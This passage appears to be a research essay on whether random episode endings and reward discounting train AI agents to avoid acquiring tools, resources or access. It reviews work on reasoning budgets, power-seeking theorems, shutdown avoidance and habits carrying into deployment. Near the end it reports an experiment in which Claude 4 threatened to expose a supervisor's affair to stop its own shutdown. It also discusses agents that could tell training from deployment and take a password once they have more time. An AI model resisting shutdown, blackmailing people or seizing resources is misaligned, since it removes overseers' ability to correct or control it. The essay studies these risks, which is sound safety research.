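The version that always used the full budget achieved all of the improvement over GRPO in full-budget accuracy and 1.9 of the 3.0 points of improvement in average accuracy. Random budgets added only the remaining 1.1 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from better summaries and less noisy training.

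Random budgets did better in another comparison. When Qi and colleagues changed only the reasoning objective in GRPO, the linear prior shortened the reasoning and improved accuracy at both the full budget and shorter ones. Direct penalties on length also shortened the reasoning but lowered accuracy. Scoring unfinished reasoning may therefore help by itself, even if it adds nothing to full-budget accuracy when combined with the other techniques.

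They also argue that improving accuracy across budgets should improve accuracy at the full budget, because the average across budgets can't exceed the full-budget accuracy if the summaries are as good as possible, but this doesn't follow. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always finds its answer within 2,000 tokens, while another is right 80% of the time but needs more than 6,000. Under the uniform prior, the first averages 0.6 and the second 0.2, so training favours the less accurate model. The second model invests more tokens in reasoning, but the budget usually runs out before it can answer.

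### Budgets that change during training

A fixed prior treats an easy problem and a hard one alike. Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, instead adjust the budgets as the model improves. They sort problems into groups by difficulty and draw each budget from a bell-shaped distribution, restricted to between 256 and 4,096 tokens. The centre of the distribution for each group is

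μ₀(1 − 0.6ρ) + 0.3(1 − ρ) × 4,096,

where μ₀ is the group's starting value and ρ is the share of its problems that the model currently solves. With a starting value of 1,500, the centre is about 2,700 tokens if the model solves none of the problems, 1,660 if it solves half and 600 if it solves all of them. The schedule therefore leaves room for long reasoning on hard problems and squeezes it out where the model no longer needs it.

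Their method, called BACR, also tells the model its budget, so this training gives it no general reason to avoid long preparation.

BACR adds a progress bonus of 0.3 times the change in score from one cut-off to the next. These changes add up to the final score whenever the progress occurred, so the bonus gives extra weight to the longest cut-off. Rahman and colleagues intend the reward as a whole to encourage early answers and discourage unnecessary tokens, but only the ordinary scores at earlier cut-offs favour an early answer.

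On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, BACR scored 61.5% with a budget of 1,024 tokens, compared with 58.2% for AnytimeReasoner. Adding the schedule to a version that was already given its budget raised accuracy by 0.6 points. These results need independent confirmation because the paper contains basic errors. It claims that BACR's 61.5% "surpasses" the 62.4% that GRPO scored with twice the budget. It also claims that the combined gain from BACR's components exceeds the sum of their separate gains, but the two are equal in its reported figures.

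### Discounting length directly

The simplest alternative to a random limit is to discount the reward for a longer response, but most language-model training doesn't do this. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026), a survey, reports that developers commonly set the discount factor γ to 1 because responses have a finite length. A correct answer then counts the same after 100 tokens as after 10,000, provided it fits within the limit. A random limit that scored interrupted responses as zero would therefore change the objective substantially. Even a 0.01% chance of interruption at each token would reduce the expected score of a correct 10,000-token response from 1 to 0.37.

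Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each reasoning token. A hidden 1 − γ chance of being cut off at each reasoning token, with no credit for interrupted answers, would produce the same expected reward. They don't discount the separate reward for correct formatting or count the tokens of the final answer. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 point. The model sometimes left out required formatting or shortened the answer, for example by dropping zeros from a long number.

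They also prove that, with a finite set of policies, any γ close enough to 1 makes the best policy the one with the highest success rate, and uses length only to break ties. For small discounts, the expected reward is approximately

s × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)],

where s is the success rate and L is the average length of a successful attempt. As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks towards zero, while any difference in success rates remains.

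Suppose a model can reason for 200 tokens and be right 78% of the time, or for 400 tokens and be right 80% of the time. With γ = 0.9999, the longer option has the higher expected reward, 0.769 compared with 0.765. With γ = 0.999, the shorter one is better, 0.639 compared with 0.536. The two options have equal expected reward at about γ = 0.99987.

Ayoub and colleagues use the theorem to argue that developers can shorten reasoning, up to a point, without losing accuracy. But the theorem also shows that a discount weak enough to preserve the best accuracy can't discourage useful investment. In the example, the extra 200 tokens raise the success rate by 2 points, so any such γ preserves that investment and removes only tokens that don't improve the result. The same holds for a random limit with an equivalent hazard, so a designer who wants an agent to forgo useful tools has to accept a lower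 success rate.

The theorem doesn't supply a practical value for γ. The paper's general formula guarantees one that is safe, but with as many possible states as a language model has, that value is far too close to 1 to be useful. Ayoub and colleagues recommend searching for the lowest γ that preserves training accuracy. They tested the method with four models, and these are some of the results:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discount | Tokens, no discount | Tokens, discount |
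|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OlympiadBench | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, OlympiadBench | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Discounting shortened responses by 13% to 43% across all 12 comparisons, and accuracy fell slightly in three. Accuracy stayed similar partly because the researchers considered only values of γ with which the model matched or exceeded the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. The gain on AIME 2025 amounts to less than two of its 30 problems. In a separate test with a smaller model, stronger discounts shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy.

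The 0.95-per-turn discount that Ma and colleagues tested reduced success much more. It shortened attempts by 9% for their smallest model and 20% for the middle one, compared with GRPO. They also tried discounting only in groups where every attempt had succeeded, so that the "length tax" applied only to tasks the model could already do.

| Model | Tasks completed, no discount | Discount in all-success groups only | Discount in all groups |
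|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 72% | 72% | 68% |
| Middle | 78% | 74% | 68% |
| Largest | 79% | 74% | 65% |

The narrower discount did not hurt the smallest model's performance, but it still lowered the others' scores by 4 to 5 points. Models that learn to take fewer turns on tasks they can do seem to carry that habit over to tasks that need more turns.

The strength of the discount probably explains much of the difference between the two papers. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, a reward 20 turns away keeps only 36% of its weight. Ma and colleagues tested no value between 0.95 and 1, while Ayoub and colleagues searched for one that preserved accuracy. The tasks also differ. An agent has to make certain tool calls to change five settings, while a written solution to a maths problem often contains unnecessary text.

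### Testing the effect on resource acquisition

The experiments on AnytimeReasoner, BACR, discounted reasoning and ProCredit measured accuracy or task completion, and the number of tokens or turns. None measured whether training made an agent acquire fewer tools, permissions or other resources. Shorter responses are weak evidence that it did, because a model can use fewer tokens and still take any quick opportunity to gain access.

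A direct test would offer agents an optional resource and vary its set-up length and gain separately. It would compare episodes that stop at hidden random times with episodes fixed at the same average length and with an endless discounted task. According to the calculations, agents should build a 15-step tool with a gain of 2 under a 5% hazard or in an endless task with γ = 0.95, but not when episodes always end at 20 steps. If the gain is 1, they should not build it in any of the three conditions.

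The discounted task would also help separate the effect of the incentive from the difficulty of learning. If agents built the more valuable tool under discounting but not under random stops, the likely cause would be noisy training, since the investment is worth the same under both objectives.

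## Whether restraint learned under random endings persists in deployment

A designer who trains an agent with random endings may want it to stay restrained afterwards, in deployments that run for much longer. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. Random endings in training lower the payoff of acquiring tools, resources or access.
2. The network therefore learns not to acquire them.
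3. It keeps that habit when a deployment outlasts the training episodes.

The break-even rule supports the premise about payoffs for slow set-ups only when the comparison is with the same task without the hazard, not with a task of the same average length that has a fixed end. The rule doesn't cover what a network learns or how the network behaves under new conditions.

### How power-seeking depends on the discount factor

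The best-known theorems about acquisition seem to favour the design, because the most widely applicable ones need a discount factor of 1. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure how well placed an agent is to pursue many different goals. The power of a state s is

(1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the value of the state under the best policy, R(s) is the reward for being there now, and the average runs over many possible reward functions. The factor in front turns a total into a reward per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state that lets it settle in the better of two places has a power of 2/3.

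Turner and colleagues then shuffle any assignment of rewards to states. An action tends to be optimal if at least as many of the shuffled assignments make it optimal as make the alternative optimal. Some of their results hold at every γ, but only if one branch of the environment contains an exact copy of the other, including its delays. The results that apply more widely, including the result that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, require γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward counts and a finite delay does not lower it.

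A small example, simpler than theirs, shows why delay matters. An agent can step into a near room and stay there, or walk down a corridor for ten unrewarded steps and then settle in any of three far rooms. The four rooms pay 1, 2, 3 and 4 per step, in some order. If the near room pays 3, the corridor is better only when 4γ¹⁰ exceeds 3, so the best action changes at γ = 0.972. Counting all 24 ways of assigning the rewards gives:

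| Hazard | Equivalent γ | Assignments that favour the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 1 | 18 of 24 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 18 of 24 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 12 of 24 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 6 of 24 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0 of 24 |

Without the corridor, the side with three rooms would win in 18 of 24 assignments, whatever the hazard. A training hazard therefore makes options that take time to reach less attractive without affecting nearby ones, much as it discourages slow tools but not quick ones.

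The theorems support the design less than this might suggest. Proving a result only at γ = 1 leaves open whether the tendency persists at lower values, and in the example a 1% hazard changes nothing. The claim about accumulating resources remains a conjecture. Gaining more power also isn't always optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' environments, the action that leads to more power (3/4 compared with 2/3) is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

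### Objections to counting reward functions

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that these theorems establish much less than people infer from them. He objects partly that they concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas the worrying claim is that agents will take resources from people. Power in this technical sense is the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could equally use it for a harmless goal such as saving whales.

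He also describes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it only counts sheep. This trick should not work, but by the same counting argument, most reward functions now favour going there. In the four-room example, if the near room stands for shutdown, splitting it into 30 nearly identical rooms and shuffling 33 different rewards raises the share of assignments that favour shutdown from a quarter to at least 30 in 33. If a sensible agent would treat all 30 rooms alike, counting them separately was a mistake, and so was counting shutdown as one state among many.

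Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about any actual agent by shuffling rewards. If someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, their upbringing and learning made the reverse preference unlikely, so they didn't avoid it by luck. Training might similarly make reversed preferences unlikely in an agent.

I think the Dreamland objection is the most damaging, because it uses the theorems' own method against them. But it doesn't affect the break-even rule, which depends only on whether a tool increases one known reward. An agent rewarded for each completed task can therefore have a reason to acquire computing power even if most conceivable rewards would give it none.

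### Many goals fit the same training behaviour

Theorems about optimal policies also do not establish what a network learns. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and a later chapter of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they model as a reward function, and consider every goal under which its training behaviour would be optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When testers move the coin, the agent runs past it to the end.

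Their theorem concerns an agent in a new situation, from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. It can shut down and collect the shutdown state's reward once, or carry on. If its goal favours shutting down, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting produces a goal that favours carrying on, provided the discounted number of visits is above 1. The new goal fits the training data just as well, because the agent visited neither state in training. With n such revisitable states, at least n goals favour avoiding shutdown for each goal that favours accepting it. If all the goals are equally likely, four such states make the chance of avoiding shutdown at least 80%.

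The theorem still mostly applies under a training hazard, even though it requires a high enough discount factor. If the agent first reaches a state after d steps and can then stay there, the discounted number of visits is γ^(d − 1)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, this exceeds 1 for every such state up to 59 steps away, and at γ = 0.8 for every one up to 8 steps away. Even an agent that carried its training hazard into deployment as a permanent discount could therefore have many states that satisfy the theorem's condition.

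The weak point is the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad gives the example of an unattended albino snake. By the theorem's logic, an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is no more likely to leave this one alone than to steal it. He considers this implausible because modern networks generalise from features such as theft and danger.

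That reply helps the random-ending design only if the network has learned the right feature. An agent that leaves a password alone because using it would be unauthorised still has that reason in a longer deployment. But if it leaves the password alone because the episode will probably end too soon, it will take the password once it has more time, provided it generalises sensibly.

Training behaviour may not show why an agent avoids early investment. A constant hazard and the equivalent discount favour the same policies, so a permanently impatient agent and a patient one that allows for the risk of ending can behave identically throughout training. If a 5% hazard is then removed, the impatient agent still rejects a tool that takes 15 steps to build and has a gain of 1, while the patient agent builds it if the run is long enough.

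### Fixed habits and estimates of the time left

Consider two agents trained under a hidden 5% hazard. One learns a fixed habit for each kind of tool. The other estimates how much time is left and chooses whatever earns more. Both earn 1 per step from ordinary work, and each deployment has a known length:

| Gain from a 15-step tool | Deployment length | Agent with a fixed habit | Agent that estimates the time left |
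|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 steps | Works, earns 20 | Works, earns 20 |
| 0.5 | 100 steps | Works, earns 100 | Builds, earns 127.5 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 steps | Works, earns 1,000 | Builds, earns 1,477.5 |
| 2 | 20 steps | Builds, earns 15 | Works, earns 20 |
| 2 | 100 steps | Builds, earns 255 | Builds, earns 255 |

With a gain of 0.5, the agent that estimates the time left starts building once it expects more than 45 steps to remain, while the agent with a fixed habit still holds back. But with a gain of 2, building was the better policy under the training hazard, so the habitual agent builds even in a deployment too short to recover the investment.

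Whether an agent learns to adjust to the time left depends partly on what training rewards. Estimating the time left brings no extra reward if every episode has the same termination hazard and nothing indicates how much time remains. When each training prompt states a different budget, the agent gets more reward by responding to it. A language model may also have already learned from text how to use such statements.

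Experiments described earlier give some evidence that habits persist. Pardo and colleagues' standard robots still showed the effects of a short time limit in much longer tests, and the models that Xu and colleagues trained under token budgets still wrote less after the budgets were removed. Neither result concerns acquisition. The robots had no information about the longer horizon, so they couldn't have adapted to it, and a model that writes less may just have stopped writing text it didn't need.

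In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study the related question of whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in testing will behave the same way in a slightly different deployment. Suppose every policy within some margin ε of the best return shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that, in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but allows the agent to leave. A tiny change to the environment can create such a state, and the guarantee then fails. For language models, they instead bound how quickly the chance of not shutting down can rise as the inputs change.

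The margin matters because a 15-step tool with a gain of 1 isn't worth building under a 5% hazard but becomes the better choice once the hazard falls below about 4.5%. A guarantee that covers only small changes is of little use when deployment removes the hazard altogether. Gunter and colleagues note that heavy discounting can make an objective favour shutdown, but that helps only if the discount is part of what the agent learned.

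### Language models told the chance of ending

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models respond to a stated hazard. They entered models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, alongside ten classic strategies such as copying the opponent's last move. Before every move, the prompt gave the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round, and told the model to maximise its total score. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier example, so cooperating with an unforgiving partner was worthwhile at hazards of 10% and 25% but not at 75%. The table shows how often each model cooperated:

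| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | Not tested |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much like the agent that estimates the time left. Without extra training, it stopped making early sacrifices when too little time remained for them to be worthwhile. GPT-4o mini moved in the opposite direction, and it had been eliminated from the tournament by the third of five phases.

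Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once. Successful strategies multiplied between phases, so the models also faced different opponents at different hazards. Comparing only the moves that followed mutual cooperation partly allows for this difference. After such rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated again 99% of the time at a 10% hazard, 98% at 25% and never at 75%, though such rounds must have been rare at 75%. The models' written reasons often mentioned the chance of ending, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it caused their moves.

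The study's larger gap for the safety argument is that nobody had trained these models on the game with a termination hazard, so it can't show whether a trained habit would persist when a prompt promises a long run. It measured cooperation in a famous game, and a model may cooperate because it imitates friendly behaviour rather than because it expects a return. The models were also small, and current ones are far more capable.

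An agent that knows when it will end can give up on long investments, but it can also try to delay or prevent the ending. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

### How far a designer can rely on the habit

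The best argument for random endings is that the designer needs neither a list of forbidden resources nor knowledge of the agent's goals. Agents trained to be brief under a budget have also stayed brief after the budget was removed, so restraint learned under random endings may persist too. The designer can also keep random endings in deployment. Acquiring resources slowly then remains a poor strategy whether the agent calculates or follows habits, so restraint doesn't depend on how the training generalises.

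However, if random termination continues in deployment, few long tasks will finish. An agent that can influence when the episode ends also has an incentive to prevent termination, which DReST tries to train away. If the designer switches random termination off to allow long tasks, the agent's restraint again depends on habits learned in training.

Relying on habit is hardest to justify for agents that plan. Suppose an agent trained under a 5% hazard suspects that its current run will last 1,000 steps. Building the 15-step tool with a gain of 0.5 loses 6.1 points on average if the hazard still applies, and gains 477.5 if the run is long. An agent that maximises its expected total should therefore build if it thinks the probability of a long run is at least 1.3%. Each step without an ending raises that probability. For an agent that starts at 0.5%, building becomes better than never building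 after 19 such steps.

A designer could reply that trained networks needn't calculate like this, and GPT-4o mini's results show that a model can read a stated hazard and barely use it. The designer could also teach the agent to disregard such statements by promising 1,000 steps in many training prompts and then ending the episodes at random, though the agent would then do somewhat worse on tasks that really are long. This training would fail if the agent could tell training from deployment by other signs. The reply is therefore most convincing for agents with little ability to plan, which are also least able to benefit from a long deployment.

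A test could train agents under a hidden 5% chance of termination at each step, then offer them the same tool to build in prompts that truthfully state whether they have 20, 100 or 1,000 steps. An agent that learned restraint as a fixed habit would do ordinary work in all three cases, while one that considers the time left would build the tool when it has 100 or 1,000 steps.
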